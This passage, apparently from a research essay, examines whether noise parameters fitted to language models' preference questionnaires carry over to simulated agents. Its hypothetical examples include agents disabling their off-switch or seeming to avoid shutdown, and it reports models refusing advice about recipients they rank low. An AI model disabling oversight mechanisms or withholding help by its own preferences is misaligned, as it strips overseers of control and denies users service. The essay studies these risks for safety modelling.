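An ordinary position bias fits both findings equally well. Suppose GPT-4o has a definite preference between the car and $3,000, but adds a fixed bonus to the score of the option labelled "A". The bonus decides the answer when it is larger than the preference and has no visible effect when it is smaller. This would produce exactly the pattern seen with the three sums. Averaging would also improve the held-out fit, because the bonus helps each option once and largely cancels out.

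Buchanan and Foster tested the clearest case of indifference by offering models two identical portfolios. Nine of their twelve models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B (58%), Gemma 2 9B (60%) and Llama 3.1 70B (87%). They see no economic harm in this, since the portfolios are the same, and write that the bias appears only in such cases. But elsewhere they describe it as affecting "nearly identical options", and in their statistical model they include it as a constant for every pair.

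It matters a great deal whether the bonus for the favoured letter shrinks when the options differ. For Gemma 4 31B, the bonus is at least 10 units of log-odds between identical portfolios, while an extra percentage point of expected return adds about 1.5. If the bonus stayed the same for unequal portfolios, it would outweigh an advantage of about seven percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bonus is only about 0.33, but a percentage point of return adds only 0.039, so the same assumption gives about 8.5 points. A model that splits its answers almost evenly between the letters may therefore be as biased, relative to the weight it gives returns, as one that always gives the same letter. Plotting how often the answer changes with option order against the difference in return would show how far the bonus extends to unequal portfolios.

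A 50–50 split is a fair summary of the model's preference if the model is indifferent, but if a bonus is hiding a preference, the split understates it and the fitted β will be too low.

### Averaging the answers or averaging the log-odds

The error that option order introduces into the fitted gap depends on whether the researcher averages the answers or the log-odds. Suppose one option is better than another by 1 unit of log-odds, and whichever option comes first gains 3 units. The better option has log-odds of 4 when it comes first and −2 when it comes second, so it wins 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. Averaging the answers gives a win rate of 55%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.2 in a Bradley–Terry fit. Averaging the log-odds gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the correct gap.

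For three evenly spaced options with this bias, a researcher who asks about each pair once, in a random order, will find a cycle rate of 23.9%, compared with 12.7% without the bias. The inverse formula converts 23.9% to a gap of 0.25, so the estimated β is a quarter of its true value.

Lowering the temperature then moves the averaged answers closer to chance, the opposite of what the formula implies. At a temperature of 0.5, the log-odds double to 8 and −4. The model answers more predictably in each order, but the better option's win rate, averaged over both orders, falls from 55% to 51%. The relation β₁/T holds only for answers in a fixed order or for log-odds that the researcher has already corrected.

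The coin flip also changes how the simulated agent behaves. If GPT-4o chooses between the car and the $3,000 a hundred times with the car listed first, it takes the car every time. An agent fitted to the averaged answers takes the car about 50 times, whichever option is listed first. Whoever orders the list can therefore decide the real model's choice but not the simulated agent's. Reversing the order of the moral questions' options in *Do large language models rank moral values?* usually changed the ranking or the cycles, so there this control would extend well beyond single pairs.

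Suppose the model is close to indifferent between leaving an off-switch alone and disabling it. Ten simulated agents that each flip a coin will all make the same choice once in 512 trials on average, whereas ten copies of a model that always picks the first option will do so every time. If the menu lists disabling the switch first, all ten copies will disable it. A simulation built on the averaged β would match the average rate of disabling over both orders but miss the case in which all ten copies disable the switch together.

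### Estimating position bias separately

Buchanan and Foster corrected for letter bias by asking each question in both orders and taking the log-odds of "A" over "B" each time. Swapping the options reverses the sign of the preference but leaves the letter bias unchanged, so half the difference between the two values is the preference and half their sum is the bias. With log-odds of 4 and 2 for "A", the preference is 1 and the bias is 3. For closed models, whose scores they could not read, they added a constant to the choice model to account for the average advantage of "A". This works less well if the bias varies from pair to pair.

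Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, instead estimates two error rates for each model, one for when the better text comes first and one for when it comes second. Six models compared 100 texts of each of five types, at a temperature of 0.1. Because nobody knows which text is better, Li simulates tables of answers with many different error rates and keeps the rates whose win counts differ from those of a perfect ranking by as much as the model's do. For ChatGPT (GPT-4.1 mini) and short poems, the estimates were 15.5% with the better poem first and 10.0% with it second, compared with 13.0% when Li fitted one rate for both. This suggests a slight preference for the second poem, though Li cautions that the difference between the two rates is not significant.

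This method seems to miss much of the position effect. With an error rate of 13% in each order, the two orders should disagree on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%, of pairs. Using each order's own error rate instead gives about 22%. ChatGPT's answers disagreed on 39%.

The disagreements also look more systematic than random. Three complete runs produced 1,931, 1,928 and 1,932 of them among 4,950 pairs, whereas independent random errors would typically shift the count by about 30 between runs. Most of them are probably between poems of similar quality, where they have little effect on the win counts that the method relies on. That would match GPT-4o's pattern with the car and the money, which an agent that errs at random on 13% of its choices would not reproduce.

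Li also tried adding a position term to the Bradley–Terry model, but many of the estimates fell at the edge of the search range. This isn't strong evidence against such terms, because the search picked the value that made the fitted scores most or least spread out, not the one that best predicted the answers.

### Wording

Rewording a question can change the noise even when it leaves the ranking almost intact. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced the labels "A" and "B", and placed the question inside long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted means remained highly correlated across these variations, but as with temperature, that correlation would not show a change in the noise scale.

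Two other studies suggest that wording does affect the noise. Li tried three variants of the prompt: one that didn't name the type of text, one in Chinese, and one without the opening instructions. Each changed the estimated error rate by 35% to 39% on average, usually upward. Qwen's rate more than doubled in Chinese, while Claude's changed by no more than about 10% under any variant. Raising a 13% error rate by 37%, to 17.8%, lowers the corresponding log-odds from 1.90 to 1.53 and so reduces β by about a fifth.

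In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Qwen 3 8B's cycle rate rose from 4.3% to 6.0% when they presented the same portfolios in a compact table, and to 9.9% when they replaced a few words with neutral synonyms. These percentages are based on at most a dozen cycles, but they come from the model's scores, so sampling noise did not cause the differences. Wording doesn't explain every irregularity, because the shortfalls Chawla and colleagues found persisted when they held wording and order fixed.

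A simulated agent has no prompt, so the modeller must decide whether to count variation between wordings as noise. If the real model will be given the same kind of decision in many phrasings, it makes sense to pool several wordings in the questionnaire and let the differences in its answers lower β. But a model in a fixed product may be given one template thousands of times, and the pooled β would then include variation between wordings that doesn't occur in use.

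## Whether the noise parameter keeps its meaning in a simulator

Suppose a modeller has accounted for temperature, option order and wording, and has a β that describes how one language model answers one kind of question. Premise 3 is that she can use this β in a simulator, where the rewards, the list of options and the number of decisions are all different. Each difference can change how noisily the agent behaves, even though β stays the same.

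### Units

Doubling every reward in the simulator has the same effect as doubling β, as with the rescaled Pac-Man utilities. A perfect maximizer would behave the same after the doubling, so someone used to programming maximizers may not expect a noisy agent's behavior to change. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls any claim about the "right" temperature vacuous unless the reward scale is also fixed.

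The discount factor also affects the scale, because an agent that looks ahead applies β to an action's value, the discounted sum of the rewards expected to follow it. Suppose one of two paths pays 0.1 more per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the difference in value is 1, and an agent with β at 0.51 takes the better path 62% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is 10, and the agent takes the better path 99.4% of the time. A modeller who raises the discount factor only to make the agent more patient therefore also makes its choices much less noisy.

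Comparing β values within one simulator is safer. Pitis proves that raising β never lowers the agent's expected reward if the rewards and discounting stay the same. An agent with β at 1 will therefore have at least as high an expected reward as one with β at 0.5, even if the modeller can't tell which is closer to the language model.

Changing the agent's attitude to risk can change the units too. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) compares a sure $5 with a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. It uses a standard formula for the utility of m dollars, m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where ω measures risk aversion. Without noise, an agent takes the gamble if ω is below 0.19. The table shows how often the agent takes the gamble with two kinds of noise.

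| Risk aversion ω | Takes the gamble, error added to utilities (β = 1) | Takes the gamble, error added to ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.19 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |

In the middle column, once ω passes about 0.75, the agent takes the gamble more often as it becomes more averse to risk. A high ω shrinks the differences between utilities. At an ω of 5, the two options differ by only 0.22 units, so the noise nearly hides the agent's strong preference for the sure $5. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the same reversal eventually occurs for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone. Their proof covers the two most common utility formulas and any independent and identically distributed errors, including normal ones. A modeller who raises ω to make an agent more cautious, without changing β, could therefore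 make it gamble more.

Their remedy is to add the random error to ω instead of to the utilities. The right-hand column uses a standard logistic error on ω, and the rate falls steadily. The choice of model also affects estimates from real data. For 253 experimental subjects, average estimated risk aversion was 0.66 with errors on the utilities and 0.75 with errors on ω. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Impatience can produce a similar reversal, but they argue that it matters less in practice, and their two estimates of impatience were almost identical (0.27 and 0.26).

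### The number of options

A questionnaire offers two options at a time, but a simulated agent may choose among a hundred. The table shows how often a Boltzmann agent and a Thurstonian agent pick the best option when the other options are all worse by the same amount. Both agents pick the better of two options 92.9% of the time. For the Boltzmann agent, this means a gap of 2.57 logistic units (log-odds) between the two. The Thurstonian agent has the same error variance for every option.

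| Options | Boltzmann agent picks the best | Thurstonian agent picks the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 10 | 59% | 70% |
| 100 | 12% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 14% |

Under the Boltzmann rule, 99 equal rivals have the same combined weight as one rival whose utility is ln(99), or about 4.6 units, higher than each of theirs. This more than cancels the best option's lead of 2.57. The Thurstonian agent does better because very large errors are rarer under a normal distribution than under a Gumbel distribution, so one of the 99 rivals is less likely to get an error large enough to win.

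Pairwise answers barely help in choosing a column, because the two formulas nearly agree for pairs. Pitis notes that the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that singles out the Boltzmann rule, imposes no restriction when there are only two options. Any rule that favours the better option by an amount depending on the utility difference satisfies it. Yellott proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and independent, identically distributed errors, only Gumbel errors satisfy it. A modeller whose agent will face long menus therefore needs to have the language model choose from long menus too.

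The number of actions also depends on how finely the agent's behavior is divided. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven responses of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann rule gives the ten paraphrases about 91% of the probability between them, although the eleven responses have only two distinct meanings.

The same arithmetic applies to dangerous actions. Suppose leaving an off-switch alone is 2.57 logistic units better than disabling it. If the simulator has one action for disabling the switch, a Boltzmann agent takes it 7% of the time. If the programmer lists ten equivalent actions for disabling it, the agent disables the switch 43% of the time, with the same β and preferences.

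*LESS is More* (2020) describes this problem in robots that predict human movement. If a person can go left or right around an obstacle, adding more paths on the right that hardly differ greatly lowers the probability the Boltzmann model assigns to going left. The model comes from a theory of choices among distinct options, but paths through a room vary continuously. The paper proposes a model that limits the influence of similar options.

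Another remedy is nested logit, in which the agent chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within it. If β within the group is five times β between groups, the ten ways of disabling the switch raise the rate from 7% to 11% instead of 43%. The modeller still has to decide which actions belong together, and she can't infer that from a cycle rate.

### Catastrophic actions

How often a simulated agent does something disastrous depends on how the choice formula behaves at large utility gaps, where a questionnaire has the least data. For example, if a catastrophic action is 10 logistic units worse than the only alternative, the logistic formula implies that the agent will choose it about once in 22,000 decisions.

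| Kind of noise | Chance of the catastrophic action per decision | Chance of at least one in 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 0.005% (1 in 22,000) | 0.09% |
| Normal errors, scaled to match Boltzmann on close pairs | 1 in about 500 million | 1 in about 24 million |
| Lapse rate of 10% | 5% | 64% |

Because lapses don't become rarer as the stakes rise, a modeller who fits a Boltzmann model to a language model with lapses could understate the risk of catastrophe by a factor of about a thousand.

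A researcher could test for lapses this frequent by asking the language model 100 times about a pair with an extremely large gap. If the lapse rate is 10%, she has less than a 1% chance of seeing no errors. But even if she sees none, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Distinguishing the error rate under the Boltzmann formula from the rate under the normal formula would take tens of thousands of answers, so simulated catastrophe rates far below 1% depend mostly on the assumed formula.

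A lapse is also hard to translate into action. If it comes from a refusal to choose, the language model might do nothing in a simulator that allows it, and that could be the safest action available. If the modeller makes the agent act at random during a lapse, the danger depends on the share of available actions that are catastrophic. With 100 actions and a lapse rate of 10%, lapses produce a catastrophe in 0.1% of decisions if one action is catastrophic, and in 5% if fifty are.

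### One choice or twenty

An agent can be noisy once, when it adopts a plan, or separately at every action. Suppose each of 20 steps offers a right and a wrong action, 2.57 logistic units apart. An agent with independent errors gets each step right 92.9% of the time but all 20 right in only 23% of runs. This agent usually fails if a single wrong action ends the run. But if each mistake only lowers the reward by 2.57 units, the agent averages about 1.4 mistakes per run and still gets most of the available reward.

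Each step may also be worth much less than an item on the questionnaire. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* were finished states of the world, so they resemble the results of whole plans more than single actions. Suppose two agents have the same β, and the better of two 20-step plans is 2.57 units ahead in total, with the advantage spread evenly over the steps. An agent that chooses one plan and keeps to it gets 93% of the available gain on average. An agent that chooses again at each step faces a gap of only 0.13 units each time, so it chooses correctly at 53% of the steps and gets 53% of the gain on average.

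A modeller must also decide how the agent values its own future choices. In a common method, known as soft planning, the value of a situation is

V = (1/β) × ln(sum of exp(β × value) over the available actions)

This is higher than the average value of the agent's choices, and the difference acts as a bonus for having options. Pitis derives this formula from a set of axioms and says that using it is a design decision about whether the agent values its ability to choose.

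The bonus can determine the result of a safety study. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which ends the run, or carry on and then choose one of ten further actions. Every outcome is worth zero. An agent without the bonus carries on half the time. An agent with the bonus carries on 91% of the time, whatever its β, because ten of the eleven complete plans begin with carrying on. A researcher could mistake this for a drive to avoid shutdown, even though the agent has no preference about it.

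Soft planning can also fail at low β. In one of Pitis's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of everything that follows, while a risky action gives a reward of −25 and doubles that weight. A perfect maximizer always takes the safe action, for a total reward of 20. But a soft planner gives the risky action some probability, and if β is below about 0.38, the equations for its value have no finite solution. Pitis shows that this can't happen if the far future eventually stops mattering under every policy. A modeller whose simulator includes compounding investments would need to check this condition before importing a low β.

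### A ranking that lasts

Errors that persist from one action to the next cause a different problem. Suppose an agent can leave its off-switch alone (A), ask permission to disable it (B), or disable it (C). The language model it imitates ranks these A-B-C 70% of the time and C-B-A 30% of the time, with neighbouring options 3 logistic units apart in each ranking. Whether real language models contain such mixtures is disputed, but the example shows what the conversion would do to one.

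On the questionnaire, the language model draws a ranking for each answer. The first ranking picks A over B 95.3% of the time and the second does so 4.7% of the time, so overall A beats B in 0.7 × 95.3% + 0.3 × 4.7%, or 68.1%, of answers. B beats C at the same rate, and A beats C 69.9% of the time. The cycle rate is therefore

0.681² × 0.301 + 0.319² × 0.699 = 21%

The inverse formula converts this to an x of about 0.48, so the modeller builds an agent with one ranking, A-B-C, and 0.48 logistic units between neighbouring options. She runs it in episodes of ten decisions, each offering all three options. The table compares this agent with the original, both when the original keeps one ranking for a whole episode and when it draws a new ranking for each decision.

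| | Original, one ranking per episode | Original, new ranking each time | Converted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A (leave alone) | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Chooses B (ask) | 5% | 5% | 31% |
| Chooses C (disable) | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Chooses C at least once in ten decisions | 32% | 97% | 88% |
| Chooses C ten times running | 18% | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 16 million |

The converted agent often asks permission, which the original almost never does. Both of the original's rankings put asking permission (option B) in the middle, so the original rarely chooses it. The converted agent has only small gaps between options, which gives each one a substantial chance of being chosen. An observer of the simulation might conclude that such agents tend to seek approval when they are uncertain.

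The bottom two rows show that the conversion can overstate or understate the danger, depending on what causes a disaster. If disabling the switch once is enough, the converted agent looks too dangerous, because it disables the switch at least once in 88% of episodes, compared with 32% for an original that keeps its ranking. If the danger comes from disabling the switch at every opportunity, the converted agent looks too safe, because it almost never does this, while the original does in nearly a fifth of episodes.

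Matching the average choice rates would not fix this, because the first two columns have the same averages. The modeller also needs to know how long a ranking lasts, which she can't learn from a questionnaire that puts each question in a new conversation.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) addresses a similar problem in predicting people. It argues that the usual model misses how a person's mistakes depend on one another over time. It instead starts with a probability distribution over whole policies (complete rules for acting) and updates it as the person acts. In the off-switch example, an observer who knew that rankings last for an episode and saw the original choose C once would expect it to choose C at the next decision with 94% probability. For the converted agent, the probability would still be 19%.

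### Learning what people want from noisy choices

Reward-learning researchers use β in the opposite direction. They observe a person's choices, assume a value for β, and infer what the person wants so that a robot can pursue it. Their experiments show that this inference can go badly wrong when β is inaccurate or the person's errors aren't random.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies three ways of telling a robot what to do: demonstrating a task, choosing between two trajectories, and stopping the robot partway. Earlier work often used the same β for all three, frequently 1. But in the formulas, β applies to every action in a demonstration, while in a comparison it applies to a single choice based on the total rewards of two trajectories.

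Seven people did a navigation task in which the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. They were close to optimal when they compared trajectories but not when they demonstrated the task. Fitting β separately improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from comparisons. We can't estimate how large the difference usually is from so few people, especially since the controls made demonstrations harder. But the study shows that β can differ for the same people with the same goals, depending on how they express those goals.

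In simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks an option that is 2 units worse than the alternative. If the robot assumes that β is 1, the person's true preferences give this choice a probability of 12%, so they remain plausible. If it assumes that β is 5, the probability is 0.005%, and the robot will infer other preferences that make the choice sensible. When the person makes no mistakes, a low β leaves the robot less certain but doesn't lead it to infer the wrong preferences.

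A robot learning from people can treat a low β as a reason to doubt its evidence. In a simulator, a low β makes the agent act more erratically, so it isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β usually helped when the people were myopic, meaning they undervalued later rewards, but not when they were too optimistic about uncertain outcomes. The fitted β was similar across goals for myopic people but varied much more for optimistic people, so a value fitted while an optimistic person pursued one goal was a poor guide to their behaviour with another. But when myopia was extreme, many different goals fitted the behaviour about equally well, and even with a fitted β the robot performed worse than one that knew the true bias.

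In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several kinds of biased people in small decision problems and in a driving task. A robot that treated a strong bias as random (Boltzmann) noise, with β set to 10, sometimes ended up with less accurate beliefs about the person's goals than it had before seeing any behaviour.

In one of Chan and colleagues' grid examples, a person values a distant reward at 4 and a nearby one at 1, but plans only a few steps ahead, so they head for the nearby one. Ignoring discounting, a Boltzmann chooser with β at 10 would do this about once in ten trillion choices. A robot that assumes the person chooses this way therefore infers that they value the nearby reward at least about as much as the distant one. In many cases, Chan and colleagues found that a robot did much better when it was given the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength.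 A robot that assumed the wrong form of myopia also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

A similar mistake could affect a simulated agent. Suppose a language model always picks the nearer reward, the nearer reward is better in exactly half the questions, and the two rewards differ in value by the same amount in every question. The model gets half the answers right, so the fitted β is 0. If the nearer reward is always better in the simulator, the language model would always choose the better reward there, but an agent with the fitted β would choose at random.

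*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a milder conclusion. For myopia and for mistaken beliefs about what actions will do, it proves that the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the size of the bias. This is compatible with the results of Chan and colleagues, since many of the biases they simulated were strong. A modeller might reasonably ignore a bias that she has measured and found to be slight.

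*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on people's comparisons of answers, but gives each comparison its own β instead of using a single β for all of them. Another language model estimates how likely the person's choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and β falls from near 1 to near 0 as that estimate rises. In tests where three-quarters of the training labels favoured a biased answer, this made the trained model more likely to choose the unbiased one. The labels were artificial, and β here is a training weight rather than a measured level of noise. Still, if reliability varies this much between questions, a modeller would need a way to decide which β applies to each decision in her simulator.

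### The same people in different tasks

Psychologists have directly tested whether a person's noise parameter carries over between tasks. Pike, Board and colleagues gave 548 people five decision tasks and fitted a model to each task in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (2026). In one task, participants repeatedly chose among four doors whose chances of reward and punishment changed gradually. In another, they learned which of two slot machines paid more. Most of the models included an inverse temperature (which plays the same role as β) or a similar parameter.

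When the researchers simulated choices from the fitted parameters and refitted the models, they recovered nearly all the parameters accurately. Most parameters were also reasonably stable for the 115 people who repeated the tasks two weeks later. But people who were consistent in one task were often not especially consistent in another. The strongest correlation between inverse temperatures in different tasks had an absolute value of 0.23 (between the doors and the slot machines), or about 0.35 when the researchers fitted both tasks together to reduce the effect of measurement error. Even at 0.35, one task's inverse temperature accounts for only about 12% of the variation between people in the other's.

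*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* argues that parameters with the same name can capture different mental processes in different tasks, because the task affects what the parameter measures.

These results come from people, and language models might vary less across tasks than people do. The conversion also depends on the amount of noise, which a correlation can't verify because it would stay perfect even if every language model were twice as noisy in the simulator as on the questionnaire. A researcher could check both points by fitting β to the same twenty language models in two tasks whose rewards share a unit, such as dollars, and comparing the values as well as their order.

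## Whether noise in stated choices predicts noise in action

Premise 4 is that a language model acts as noisily as it answers questions. This is hard to test because the noise in a simulated agent can represent three different failures.

Suppose an agent prefers a cherry to an apple but often ends up without the cherry. It may be inconsistent about what it wants and sometimes go for the apple. It may always want the cherry but pursue it weakly and give up when the path is long. Or it may try hard but make mistakes, such as taking a wrong turn. A Boltzmann-rational agent has a single parameter, β, for all three.

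Pairwise questions can reveal at most the inconsistency in a model's choices. Suppose a language model picks the cherry in 93% of its answers. When it acts, it selects the cherry as its goal just as often, but pursues it only 80% of those times and succeeds in 70% of its attempts. It then gets the cherry 52% of the time, while a simulated agent with β fitted to the answers gets it 93% of the time. If the model had always answered "cherry", the fitted β would be infinite, however often the model failed to pursue or reach the cherry.

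The three failures also respond differently to changes in the simulator. A more valuable cherry should make the agent less likely to choose the apple, and perhaps more willing to walk, but it won't help an agent that can't find the way. A longer path gives the agent more chances to give up or get lost, but it doesn't change which fruit the agent wants. If β is the only source of noise, though, higher stakes reduce every kind of error.

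### Prices that don't add up

Even inconsistency in stated preferences may not be random. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For some questions, the models had to estimate the most the user would pay for one item. For others, they were given two items with listed prices and had to estimate how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

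If the answers come from a single utility function in dollars, answers to the two kinds of question must agree. For example, if the user would pay $300 for one flight and $400 for another, and both cost $250, the price of the second should have to rise by $100 before the user is indifferent between them. Ford and colleagues found large, persistent disagreements, particularly between the two kinds of question.

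Their analysis divides each answer into the value implied by the best-fitting utility function, a persistent discrepancy, and variation between repeated calls. Repeating a question averages out the variation but leaves the discrepancy. A modeller may miss the discrepancy by asking only one kind of question, or mistake it for noise by pooling both kinds.

A language model can fail this test without making intransitive choices. Suppose it values the second flight $100 above the first when it values them separately, but only $20 above when it compares them directly. Both answers give the same ranking. If the model picks the second flight 73% of the time at equal prices, the flights are one logistic unit apart, so β is 0.01 per dollar using the $100 difference and 0.05 using the $20 difference. An agent choosing between two actions $100 apart would take the better one 73% of the time with the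 lower β and 99.3% of the time with the higher one.

The language models were estimating another person's preferences, so their own choices might be more consistent. The test also assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, which is more plausible for a hotel room than for an apartment.

### Working for a preferred outcome

A language model that ranks outcomes consistently won't necessarily work for the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models first chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving different animals, and enacting political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a Thurstonian model to each language model's choices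 in each domain. The fitted utilities predicted choices on held-out pairs with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 combinations of model and domain was 0.889.

The language models then did four writing tasks: an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident, and a translation from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each comparison paired two texts by the same model on the same task, one with a promised outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one with a promised outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promises.

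Excluding ties, the judges favoured the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, so the judges favoured that text in roughly 24% of all comparisons and the other text in 22%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference.

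| Prompts compared | How often judges favoured the first (ties excluded) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome, funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Direct instruction to make an effort, no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no promised outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

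The effort instruction improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve. Larger gaps in utility between the two promised outcomes did not reliably increase the advantage. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not produce an advantage either.

### What the null result can show

The result is good evidence that these preferences had little effect on these writing tasks. Even at the top of its interval, 53.6%, the effect of a preferred outcome is only about an eighth as large in log-odds as the effect of the effort instruction. This matters for any simulation in which agents decide how hard to work, because an agent with a high β would work harder for an outcome near the top of its ranking if that outcome were worth the effort, and these models did not.

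The promise may not have been credible, however. It is hard to believe that a sponsor will save 1,000 people if an essay wins a competition, and a model that thought the promise was fictional had no reason to work harder, even if it cared about the people. The experiment did not measure whether the models believed the promise. In *do llms have desires*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, a commenter points out that it is hard to put lives at stake in an essay task and keep the scenario realistic. The person replying agrees that the balance is tricky, because a prompt can also reveal what the researchers want the model to do.

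The harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the writing, so the models did not ignore the promises, but they may not have believed them. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and mentioning one might be enough to make the writing worse. The comparison prompt had no sponsor, so the prompts differed in more than the outcome.

Even a credible promise might provide only a small incentive. If careful writing raises a model's chance of winning by five percentage points, the extra effort is worth a twentieth of the outcome's value. The writing prompts also named one outcome at a time, while the questionnaire put two side by side. A model that chooses saving sixty giraffes over saving one jellyfish might still put the same effort into an essay for either outcome.

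Writing quality is a fair measure of whether a prompt changes a model's work, but a less certain measure of motivation. The effort instruction made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. The models may have been following an instruction about how to write, without wanting to win any more. Developers also train models to do good work for every user, so a model may prefer some users to others even if it works equally well for all of them.

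Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way do not act as incentives. Their experiment supports this for effort in writing. But most simulated agents choose directly between actions that lead to different outcomes, and a model could follow its ranking closely in such choices. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model with noisier answers acts more noisily. All seven models had coherent rankings, and they answered the preference questions at a decoding temperature of 0 but wrote at a temperature of 1.

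### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Stated preferences predict some behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two possible donation recipients they preferred, for every pair among 72. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to give to. The rankings from the advice and the stated preferences were almost the same, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 (1 would mean an identical order). When a user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

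This is evidence that a ranking can carry over from one question to another, but a rank correlation doesn't measure noise. The two questions are also very similar, since both ask the model to pick one of two names. The donation prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues say may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. Slama and colleagues counted the attempts needed to get a usable answer, and this count correlated with the preference ranking at between 0.57 and 0.83. When both recipients ranked low, refusals rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A constant lapse rate can't represent this pattern, because it applies equally to every pair.

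Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. In one test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each correct answer would help the user win money for a named recipient. Two of the five models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. The effects were small. In one model with a clear effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred.

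On longer tasks that required tools such as a web search, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference. They used only ten recipients and five runs per task and recipient, so they could have missed a small effect. Still, their results are similar to Zhou and Ackerman's in that preferences strongly affected what the models recommended and whether they helped, but hardly affected the quality of the models' work.

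### Naming the best option

Mazeika and colleagues found more support for the conversion. When they asked open-ended questions instead of offering two lettered options, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore predict more than forced choices between two letters, but the open-ended answers are still only stated preferences. This result is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, because naming a favourite takes little skill and no sustained effort.

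A modeller can't calculate β from the 60% without knowing the number of options and the utility gaps between them. The table shows the gap that would produce 60% for a Boltzmann chooser.

| Options available | Gap below the best option, in logistic units |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 10, with the other nine tied | 2.6 |
| 10, evenly spaced | 0.92 between neighbours |

The 60% rate could therefore support the conversion or count against it, depending on how many options the model had. At the gap implied by a cycle rate of 1% (2.57 units), a Boltzmann agent picks the better of two options 93% of the time, so a rate of 60% would mean that the language model was far noisier in open-ended answers than in its stated choices. If the best option had nine equal rivals, each 2.57 units below it, the agent would pick it 59% of the time, and the two results would nearly match.

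Some apparent errors may also come from the fit. If the top two options have nearly equal utilities, the fit can easily put them in the wrong order, and a model that names its true favourite is then scored as wrong.

### Choices in games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) is the closest test of the whole conversion. It estimated preferences and noise from a questionnaire, then used them to predict actions. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B answered fifteen sets of choices about money, other people and the environment. Their answers were used to estimate how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and environmental outcomes, along with a β and a lapse rate.

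The models then played three games against a scripted partner whose strategy was stated in the prompt. In one game, each player received ten tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. Each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined.

On the questionnaire, all three models gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, they gave almost no weight to their partner's payoff and less weight to the environment than they had on the questionnaire. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because the difference remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. In every game, each model earned more for itself in that round than the weights fitted to its questionnaire answers predicted.

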